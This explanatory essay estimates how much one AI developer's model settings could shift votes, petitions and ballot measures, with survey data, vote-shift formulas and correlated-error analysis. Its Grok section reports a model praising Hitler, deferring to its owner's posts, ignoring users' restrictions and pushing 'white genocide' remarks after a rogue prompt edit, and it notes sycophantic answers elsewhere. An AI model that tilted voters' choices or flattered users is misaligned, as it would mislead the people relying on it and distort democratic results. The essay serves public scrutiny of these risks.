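# How far one AI developer can shift votes and petitions when millions of people rely on its model

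## Which civic choices people hand to AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which a company has trained on huge amounts of text and then adjusted to behave in a certain way. About half of American adults use one, mostly to look things up, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Some of their questions are political, such as what a candidate stands for, what a ballot measure would do, or which of two candidates to vote for. In company meetings and some online organisations, software can also cast the vote. Since one company's model may answer the same question for millions of people, the way the company sets it up could push many of their choices in the same direction.

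NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He had it list every race and told it that he usually votes Republican, but picks a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, it summarised Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement. It found less detail about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not fill the gap with standard Democratic positions.

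That was a sensible way to handle the gap, but Johnson had given no instruction about what to do when one candidate has a long record and the other a thin one. A model's *default* is what it says or does when the user has given no instruction that settles the matter. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and sets how it behaves for its users, in this case OpenAI. Johnson also remembered that the assistant had flatly refused an earlier attempt to talk politics. OpenAI may have changed a setting since then, or he may have worded the request differently. He had no way to tell, and outside researchers are not much better able to. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose the sources those models draw on.

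### Three degrees of reliance

A voter can ask an assistant for information, such as a table of where the candidates stand, or for a recommendation based on what the voter cares about. Both are *advice*, because the voter still makes the choice. A voter can also let the assistant cast the vote. This is *delegation*, because the assistant's choice counts unless the voter steps in. An assistant that fills in a whole form and waits for its user to press "submit" is giving advice, but if it will submit the same form on Friday unless the user objects, that is delegation.

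*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran just before the November 2026 midterms. They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put a set of questions through their own accounts. Some of the questions named the issue the voter cared about most and asked whom to vote for. Two other AI models rated the replies and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. So a person who asks ChatGPT for a recommendation will nearly always get something closer to a comparison, though a comparison can still favour a side through what it emphasises. But McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were recommending candidates as well as getting voting facts wrong.

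### Where an assistant may advise and where it may vote

Public elections generally require the voter to cast the ballot. Some countries, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, let a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be another person. An assistant can suggest a choice in every race, including those for judges and school boards, but the voter must still mark the ballot. The law therefore limits what software may do, but it limits influence much less, because a tired voter can copy forty answers without weighing any of them.

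AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, imagines an AI proxy that learns a person's views from past votes and conversations and consults them only when their position on a new question is unclear. The book treats voting by such proxies in public elections as far more speculative than advice, and suggests that they might appear first outside government. It argues that people vote on few measures because they don't have time to study dozens, and that with help they could vote on hundreds. But the more items a ballot holds, the smaller the share a person is likely to have given any instruction about, and the model's default would have to cover the rest. The book warns that proxies won't work if they lean towards the views of the corporation that built them. It also raises the concern that people who stop arguing and deciding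 for themselves will get worse at both.

Shareholder meetings are already more permissive. Company law has long let shareholders authorise someone else to vote for them, and large investors, who may face thousands of meetings a year, vote through electronic platforms that can apply a written policy to each item. The investment bank JPMorgan already uses its own AI system in voting the shares it manages. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body whose token holders vote on its money and rules, is more permissive still. Its voting software typically checks that a vote comes from an account that holds the tokens or has been assigned them by a holder, so a program that controls the account can pass the check as easily as a person can.

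Identity checks on petitions and public comments vary. A petition to put a measure on the ballot in a US state usually needs handwritten signatures, which officials check against the voter rolls. Many online petition sites require only a name and an email address, and US federal agencies generally accept comments on proposed rules without verifying who sent them. An assistant that can operate a web browser could write and file such a comment without any change in the law, if the user allowed it.

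### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information in 2026 run from 8% to 40%. The lowest is from a Pew Research Center survey of 12–18 October (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A May poll by the firm Change Research found 15% (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). A late-September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found 21% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The highest figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites it next to Pew's and remarks that the answer depends on how the question is asked.

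| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Van Green) | 5,273 US adults | Are using AI chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research (caucusai) | 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters | Plan to seek political information from AI chatbots | 15% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 US adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
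| NCoC and Carter Center (Algorithms+Elections Project) | US adults | Have used AI for election-related information | 40% |

Sampling error can't explain a spread this wide, since Pew's margin is 1.5 percentage points and AP-NORC's is 2.9. Differences in wording probably explain much of it. Pew counted people who say they are using chatbots now, while AP-NORC also counted those who plan to and asked about "AI", a broader term than "chatbot". Somebody who searches Google for a candidate and reads the AI summary above the results has used AI, but might tell Pew that they don't ask chatbots about the election. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI search summaries. AP-NORC (2026), in a separate study with the data organisation USAFacts, found that daily use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% of adults in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6%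 to 11%.

Far fewer people ask for help with the choice itself. A staff report on the Fingerlakes1.com news site, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), breaks down what that 8% wanted. Candidates' positions interested 76% of them, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, or about 3% of all adults. AP-NORC's comparable figure is 10%, which again includes people who plan to ask. A fair estimate for the 2026 midterms is therefore that 3% to 10% of adults reach the second degree of reliance, seeking a recommendation. The share may be lower among people who actually voted, because younger Americans turn out less and Pew found election use at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those older.

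National averages also don't show which races people use chatbots for. Several voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for down-ballot races, the contests for minor offices that get little news coverage. A voter who has followed a Senate campaign for months can compare a chatbot's answer with what they already know, but may know nothing about the candidates for county commissioner.

*1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025), from AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the October 2025 election. Asked how likely they were to use ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 10% said likely, 13% maybe and 77% unlikely. The share who said likely was 17.2% among 18- to 34-year-olds and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over. AlgoSoc estimates that the 10% represents roughly 1.8 million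 people, but that seems to be a tenth of the whole population, including children; a tenth of the electorate is closer to 1.3 million. AlgoSoc also suspects that people underreport the habit because they think others frown on it, in which case the true number would be higher.

### Whether people would let an assistant decide

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 American adults, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for in the midterms, including 38% who were completely uncomfortable. More than a third did not object, several times the share who were asking for such help by October. Discomfort may also fade as people get used to chatbots, as it has with other technologies, though a single survey can't show whether it will.

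The evidence on letting software act alone is less direct. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports on a survey of more than a thousand people in several world regions. Around eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes settings, even if that made it slower. The examples of high stakes were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, so applying this result to voting is an inference, though a natural one. Just over 5% had used AI for civic or community organising, but 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

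These answers conflict less than they seem to. The same survey found that people trusted elected representatives less than AI chatbots and less than almost anyone else it ranked, so preferring an AI to them doesn't require much trust in the AI. A person can also think that an AI would govern better than the local member of parliament and still want to be asked before it acts in their name. The results suggest demand for assistants that prepare a choice and wait for approval. How much that approval protects people depends on whether they read what they approve.

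### A few developers behind many products

People who do ask mostly use assistants from a handful of companies. ChatGPT reached 44% of US adults in Pew Research Center's February survey, up from 34% a year earlier and 18% in mid-2023, although the earlier surveys asked whether people had "ever used" it. Google's Gemini reached 24%, Microsoft's Copilot 17%, Meta AI 14%, Grok 8%, Anthropic's Claude 6%, and Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters, 3%.

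Unlike market shares, these percentages overlap, because people use more than one assistant. They add up to 116% of adults, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has at least two. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini might ask either one about the ballot, so ChatGPT's 44% is closer to an upper limit on the share of adults who get election advice in OpenAI's own app than to an estimate of that share.

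A developer's models can reach voters through several products. Google's Gemini models power the Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of its search results and the answers in its conversational AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of more than 150,000 answers to common voter questions that treated these three as separate platforms, alongside ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. Voters may also see them as separate sources. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and has since added others, so someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be consulting one developer twice. Other businesses can rent a model and sell it under their own name. Products that share a model have a common starting point, but their answers can differ because each product adds its own instructions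 and search results.

If a well-informed friend is wrong about the school-board race, the mistake changes a vote or two and is probably offset by someone else's friend who is wrong in the other direction. But a default in a widely used model can favor the same side for everyone who leaves the choice open, whether the developer intended this or never noticed it. How much one developer's default can change a collective result depends on how many voters consult the model, how much they leave for it to settle, how often they vote as it suggests, and how far its answer differs from what they would have chosen themselves.

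## How a developer's settings reach a user's vote

Suppose a city is voting on a measure that would cap yearly rent increases at 3%. A voter asks an AI assistant, "I care most about rents; how should I vote on this measure?" Her question leaves much unspecified, and the assistant has to settle those details before recommending a vote.

### One request, step by step

The assistant first has to work out what the voter wants. She hasn't said whether she is a tenant or a landlord, or whether she means her own rent next year or the city's rents in ten years. It can guess from her wording, from earlier in the conversation, or from what it remembers about her. Developers call this kind of adaptation *personalisation*. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the user revealed a view on one topic, such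 as abortion. When the user later asked to be placed on a political scale, every system put users in the right order. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also carried its guess over to a new subject, giving answers on gun control that followed the user's views on abortion. The developer decides whether an assistant keeps a memory and how far it adapts, though a voter who notices a wrong guess can correct it in one sentence.

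The assistant then looks for sources, using a search index and a page-ranking method that the developer chooses. The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in only 39.4% of its answers to election questions. The voter has a lot of control at this step, because she can paste in the official voter guide and tell the assistant to use nothing else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidate best matched his values. Claude's answer still depended on what it could find out about each name on the ballot, and the article warns that these tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

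Next the assistant must judge what the measure would do. A rent cap tends to help tenants who stay where they are, but it can also discourage owners from letting or building homes. The assistant's answer can favour a yes or a no vote depending on which effect it stresses. The model's training and sources determine that emphasis, and the voter may not recognise it as a choice because the answer reads like plain fact. Some answers will also be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. A voter who asks the assistant for the best case on each side will still get both from the same model.

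Suppose a user asks the model how to vote on a rent cap and says that she cares most about rents. She gives no view on taxes, property rights or new construction, and rents could count for half of her decision or nearly all of it. If the cap would lower rents a little and cost the city a lot, the answer depends on how much weight rents get. She never specified that, so the model uses its default.

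Sometimes a user's instruction fits several options equally well, leaving the model to choose. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) presented five models from three companies with invented voters during Japan's February 2026 election. Most of these voters stated one policy view. When the view was left-leaning, such as opposition to amending the constitution, the models converged on the Communist Party, although two smaller parties held the same position. A user can prevent this by ranking her issues and adding a rule for ties, but hardly anyone does.

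Finally, the assistant recommends an option, compares the options or declines to do either. The developer sets the policy for which of these it does, but the voter can rephrase the question, press for an answer or try another product. If she has delegated her vote to the assistant, its answer goes directly onto the ballot.

### The developer's levers

Behind these steps are seven things that a developer can adjust. The times in the table are rough estimates.

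| Lever | How quickly it can change | What outsiders can see | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, with a new base model | Very little | Users of every product built on the model |
| Post-training | Weeks to months, with a new release | Changed answers, but not the cause | Users of every product that runs the release |
| Published behaviour rules | A day for the text, longer for the behaviour | The full text | Users of every model trained on the rules |
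| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it or it leaks | Usually users of one product |
| Search sources | Hours to days | The links, if the answer includes any | Users whose question sets off a search |
| Memory | Days, with a product update | Users may see their own saved notes, but not the inferences | Users who have memory switched on |
| Refusal policy | Hours for a filter, a new release if it is trained in | Refusals, but not who else got an answer | Anyone from one group of users to all of them |

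Training data shapes what a model knows about rent caps. *Post-training*, which follows training on general text, turns the model into an assistant and shapes how it answers. Timoneda describes how developers first show the model requests paired with good responses, and as few as 1,000 pairs can teach it to follow requests it has never seen. People then rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. OpenAI's early InstructGPT model used 33,000 prompts for the ranking stage. A guideline telling raters to prefer answers that mention housing supply might affect a few dozen of those prompts, yet it could change how the model answers every later question about rents. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which is one reason models flatter.

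Some developers publish the rules behind this training, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec tells the model not to have an agenda. But Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's public post on political even-handedness covers what the assistant should do once it has inferred a user's politics. The rules also work only as well as the training that applies them, so an outsider can learn from them what the developer wants, but the model may behave differently.

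A *system prompt* is standing instructions that the developer, or another business using the model, places before every conversation. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it as a practical, low-effort way for a provider to influence a model. Users can't always override it. In 2025, for example, Grok 4's prompt allowed the model to ignore restrictions that a user placed on its answers to subjective political questions.

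Changing the search sources can have a modest effect. Miyazaki and Hall ran the same Grok model with and without access to posts on X, Musk's social network. Access to X raised the share of recommendations going to Reiwa, a small left-wing party, by 1.9 percentage points and lowered the governing Liberal Democrats' share by 1.4 points. Outsiders can also affect which sources a model uses. Newspapers can block AI companies' crawlers, and campaigns now publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

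One developer's model can write sources that another developer's model cites. AI systems had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". xAI's settings may therefore reach people who have never used Grok.

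A developer can change its model's refusal policy overnight. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in February 2026 Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and gave only links. States United could document the change because it happened between two rounds of its tests. Refusals that depend on the user are much harder to detect, because someone who gets no answer can't tell that another user got one.

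### What happened with Grok

xAI's leadership has presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considers too progressive. Grok often disappointed on that score, and Musk complained about its answers in public. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) gives an example. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite theme of Musk's.

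Most of the known changes were edits to the system prompt. In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. Over the July 4 weekend xAI added two instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On July 11 it told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it brought back a prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

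The New York Times measured the effect of these edits in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC through xAI's developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say with the May prompt and named the left with the July 6 prompt. By July 11, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes, answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

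The test leaves little doubt that a developer can change a model's answers quickly. A few sentences in the prompt changed Grok's answers on most of the questions, and xAI reversed direction twice within about a week. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* adds that xAI's first fix after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply left, and that another update reversed this days later. The prompt did not affect every version of Grok. One that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

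The July edits were imprecise. If xAI wanted Grok to move right on every question, about 14 of the 41 answers moved left instead. These movements partly offset each other in an average over all the questions, but a ballot measure concerns one subject. A rent cap is an economic question, so the edits would more likely have pushed Grok's advice against it, while a measure on abortion might have gained support. The count shows only the direction of each movement, not its size, and an answer to a survey question isn't a recommendation on how to vote.

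How much a prompt can change a model's behavior also depends on how the model was trained. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a comment by Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain the Hitler posts, because other companies' models don't turn into Nazis when somebody changes a sentence in the prompt. If Bicking is right, xAI's looser post-training made its prompt affect the model more strongly and less predictably than the same words would affect another company's model.

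A year later, Timoneda compared two releases using the same scripted conversations about abortion, scoring answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). In February 2026, Grok 3 mirrored its users. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 gave liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7. Strong conservatives got 0.83, and moderate conservatives got 3.58, which is less restrictive than the earlier 1.9. Answers on social issues had drifted left in 2025, but on abortion the newer release had stopped agreeing with liberal users while still leaning towards conservative users' views. The evidence is limited because both versions declined to take a position most of the time and a single AI judge scored the answers. It also can't show whether xAI intended the change. With every refusal counted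 as a neutral 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, so a tester who looked only at the averages would have seen little change.

### Steering, accident and tampering

A model has a *tilt* when its answers give an option more support than its users would have given it themselves. The July 2025 edits are the clearest case of a developer creating one on purpose, since Musk announced the aim in public before the prompts changed. Part of the result was still accidental, because nobody at xAI is likely to have wanted the leftward movement on social issues. When a developer wants the tilt, asking it to test its own model more carefully achieves little. Users need to know about the tilt and be able to switch to another product, and outsiders need to be able to measure it. Disclosure duties could help with this.

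Other tilts arise without anyone choosing them. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the official prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison suggests that the model treated Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. When AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York, in a test carried by SpaceDaily, Grok looked at polls, then at Musk's posts, and noted that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok gave fuller answers, with arguments on both sides, when users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. xAI added a line to the prompt within days telling Grok to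 rely on its own analysis, and promised to fix the model itself.

The Japanese result also looks like an accident, since three competing companies are unlikely to have all decided to promote the Communist Party. Miyazaki and Hall attribute it to the party's website, which is free to read and includes a party newspaper that some models classify as independent news. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the pull towards the Communists was strongest in the Grok models, which relied mainly on national newspapers. Developers have good reason to remove such a tilt once they know about it, so the remedy is to test models on real ballots, in each country and language, before voters use them.

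Tampering is a problem of internal security. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours the account answered questions about baseball salaries and Medicaid with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI admitted the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review, but didn't name who made it. In February xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. After the May incident it promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These safeguards are sensible against a rogue employee, but they don't restrain an owner who can approve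 the edit.

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for which of these happened. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that in April, Grok was still avoiding its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had removed the February instruction and said the prompt hadn't changed since. Something other than the prompt may have been responsible. When xAI explained the Hitler posts in July, it blamed instructions that Willison could not find in the history of its published prompts. Willison suggested that xAI automatically publish every prompt as soon as it goes live. That would quickly expose both rogue and deliberate edits, but not a bias that comes from training or from the pages a model finds.

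## How to calculate the shift in a result

Four quantities determine how far a tilt moves a result, whatever caused the tilt. Suppose a whole state votes on the rent cap, and many voters ask the same model about it.

- *Usage share* (d) is the share of voters who take advice from the model or delegate to it.
- *Open share* (o) is the share of those voters' choices that their own instructions do not settle.
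- *Follow rate* (f) is the share of open choices in which the model's answer becomes the vote. It equals 1 under full delegation.
- *Tilt* (t) is the extra support that the model's answers give an option, in percentage points. If half of the users would have voted yes on their own and the model tells 70% of them to vote yes, the tilt is 20 points.

The shift in the option's share of the vote is the product of the four:

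shift = d × o × f × t

Here d × o × f is the share of all votes that the model supplies, and t is how much more those votes favour the option than they otherwise would have. In a vote between two options, a vote that moves to one option usually comes from the other, so the margin changes by twice the shift.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Ten million people vote, 20% of them consult the model, half of those leave the choice open, and the tilt is 20 points towards yes. In one column the model only advises, and its answer becomes the vote in 10% of open choices, while in the other it casts the vote.

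| | Advice (f = 10%) | Delegation (f = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the model | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Voters who leave the choice open | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Votes that the model supplies | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Net votes that move from no to yes | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Shift in the share for yes | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Shift in the margin | 0.4 points (40,000 votes) | 4 points (400,000 votes) |

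When people vote for themselves but take advice from the model, it determines only one vote in a hundred, so a 20-point tilt shifts each side's share of the vote by 0.2 points and the margin by 0.4 points. That changes the outcome only in a very close contest. If the same people let the same model vote for them, the margin shifts by 4 points, ten times as much, even though the developer has changed nothing.

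The formula gives the right answer only if each quantity describes the group that remains after the previous step. Suppose that half of the model's users leave 90% of their choices open and follow the model in 18% of those, while the other half leave 10% open and follow it in 2%. On average, users leave half of their choices open and have a follow rate of 10%. Multiplying these averages gives the model 5% of its users' votes and a shift of 0.2 points in the share for yes. The correct figures are 8.2% and 0.33 points, because most of the open choices belong to the people who follow the model more. Something like this probably happens in down-ballot races, where voters who know little about the candidates can give the model few instructions and have little reason to reject its answer.

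An estimate of tilt can also be too high, because people accept advice more readily when they already agree with it. If all 100,000 followers in the example would have voted the way the model suggested anyway, the follow rate would still be 10%, but the tilt among them and the shift would both be zero. An experiment that only counts how often votes match the advice will therefore overstate the model's influence, so it needs a comparison group that voted without the model.

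The margin does not always change by twice the shift. If a voter would have left the rent cap question blank but votes yes because the assistant suggested it, the margin grows by one vote rather than two. In a race with several candidates, the favoured candidate may take votes only from minor candidates, in which case the lead over the main rival grows by the shift itself.

### Several developers

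When voters use models from several developers, their shifts add up:

shift = d₁o₁f₁t₁ + d₂o₂f₂t₂ + …

A tilt against the option counts as negative. Suppose two developers each have half of the users in the advice example. If one model tilts 20 points towards yes and the other 20 points towards no, 10,000 votes move each way and the result stays the same. If both tilt 20 points towards yes, the result moves as far as it would if one developer had all the users.

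The usage shares in this sum can't come straight from surveys, because the average chatbot user has at least two assistants. Each vote should be counted once, under the model whose answer the voter copied, and products that run on the same model should be grouped together. A voter who checks one model against another may also be more likely to follow the answer if the two agree. Competition between developers therefore limits their combined influence only if their models tend to give different answers, and the evidence suggests that they tend not to.

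### When many voters share an error

Large votes are reliable partly because individual mistakes cancel out. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, makes this precise for questions with a right answer, such as whether a rent cap would reduce the number of new homes. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. A *correlated error*, a mistake that many users' assistants make in the same direction, does not cancel out.

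A formula from survey statistics measures the loss. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always go wrong together, then n votes carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A million votes at ρ = 0.01 count as about 100. More voters barely help, because averaging removes only the part of the error that voters don't share. However many people vote, the count can't exceed 1/ρ.

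Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses voters who each copy a common opinion leader with probability π and otherwise use their own judgement. If the leader is right as often as the voters are, the correlation ρ between two votes is π², because the leader links them only when both voters copy. In the worked example, π is the share of votes that the model supplies, d × o × f. With delegation, π is 10%, so ρ is 0.01 and the ten million votes count as about 100 independent votes. With advice, π is 1%, so ρ is 0.0001 and they count as about 10,000.

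In Karge's model, everyone who copies casts the same vote, whereas an AI model with a 20-point tilt gives different answers to different users. Suppose that voters are evenly split and that the AI model is equally likely to tilt 20 points towards either side. The correlation between votes under delegation is then 0.0016 rather than 0.01, and the ten million votes count as about 625 independent votes.

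These counts describe how far the vote share is likely to stray, not how likely the wrong side is to win. A threshold in Karge's paper is more useful for that. Suppose that 55% of voters would get the question right on their own. If 10% of all voters copy an adviser who is wrong, the right answer gets 90% × 55% = 49.5% of the vote and loses. If 1% copy, it gets 54.5% and wins comfortably. In a large electorate, the majority stays right as long as

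π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

where Δp is the right answer's lead among people who judge for themselves. The lead here is 10 points, so the limit is about 9.1%. On a question where voters lean clearly towards the right answer, many of them can copy a bad adviser without changing the result. On a close question, very few can.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models together were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Using models from different developers helped very little, because their errors had a correlation of 0.39, against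 about 0.44 for models from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

The correlation was even higher when models predicted future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of them at least one model had the right answer.

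Shared training data and model families explain only part of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that have no publicly known connection but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

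None of these tests measured political tilt, and the models in them are now old. Developers can also deliberately tilt their models in different directions, as xAI tried to do with Grok. Still, the models that all recommended the Japanese Communist Party came from three competing companies, so accidental tilts can evidently point in the same direction. Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users and each model's tilt varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the tilts are independent, the combined tilt has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If they correlate at 0.77, as the forecasting errors did, it is about 18 points, and the five developers together would have nearly as much influence as one developer with all the users.

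This also limits what a voter learns from asking several chatbots. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. Some disagreement is normal even among very good advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A voter who never sees chatbots disagree may be asking easy questions, but the chatbots may also be making the same errors.

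### How often a bloc decides

If a model gives everyone who follows it the same answer, their votes form a bloc. A standard way to measure a bloc's power is to imagine that all the other voters flip coins. With m such voters, yes and no tie on average, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of √m votes. A bloc of b votes decides the outcome whenever that gap is smaller than b. The probability is about

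2Φ(b/√m) − 1

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. For a million other voters, √m is 1,000, so a bloc of 2,000 votes covers two standard deviations on either side and decides about 95% of the time. On this account, anyone who controls 0.2% of the vote controls nearly every result.

A bloc of 2,000 would decide about 95% of contests if a million other voters each flipped a coin, but it would decide far fewer real elections. Party loyalty, the economy and the news push many voters in the same direction, so real results vary far more than coin flips would. The coin-flip margin has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. If margins instead varied around a tie with a standard deviation of 5 points, the bloc would matter only when the gap among the other voters was under 0.2 points, which would happen in about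 3% of contests. It would need about 100,000 votes to decide 95% of them.

The same assumption can be used to estimate how often the pushes in the worked example change the winner. A push of 0.4 points towards yes changes the winner only when no would have won by less than 0.4 points, which happens in about 3% of contests. The 4-point push that comes with delegation changes the winner in about 29%. Both figures are lower where results are usually lopsided. If the standard deviation of margins is 20 points, they are 0.8% and 8%.

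A campaign has to guess which contests will be close and spend its money there. A developer's default reaches every contest that users ask about, so it will affect the close ones without anyone having to predict which they are. Across 500 measures with margins that vary by 5 points, the small push from advice would change about 16 results. Those changes would all be in the same direction only if the model tilted the same way on every measure, and the Grok edits show that even a deliberate tilt can have opposite effects on different subjects.

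### What happens when people delegate to people

Some organisations have already let a few people gather many votes, without any AI. Under *liquid democracy*, each member can vote directly or delegate their vote to any other member, who can pass it on again. This appeals to people who don't have time to study every question but know someone who does.

*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) shows that delegation can make a group less accurate even when everyone chooses a better-informed delegate. In its example, one member is right 80% of the time and all the others two thirds of the time. If everyone votes, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If everyone delegates to the best-informed member, the group is right only 80% of the time. Each delegation improves the vote of the person who makes it, but together they remove the independent judgements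 that would have cancelled out that one member's mistakes. A model that knows more than most of its users could do the same harm, but only if many of them copied it. By Karge's threshold, a group whose members are right two thirds of the time can withstand a wrong adviser as long as fewer than a quarter of them copy it.

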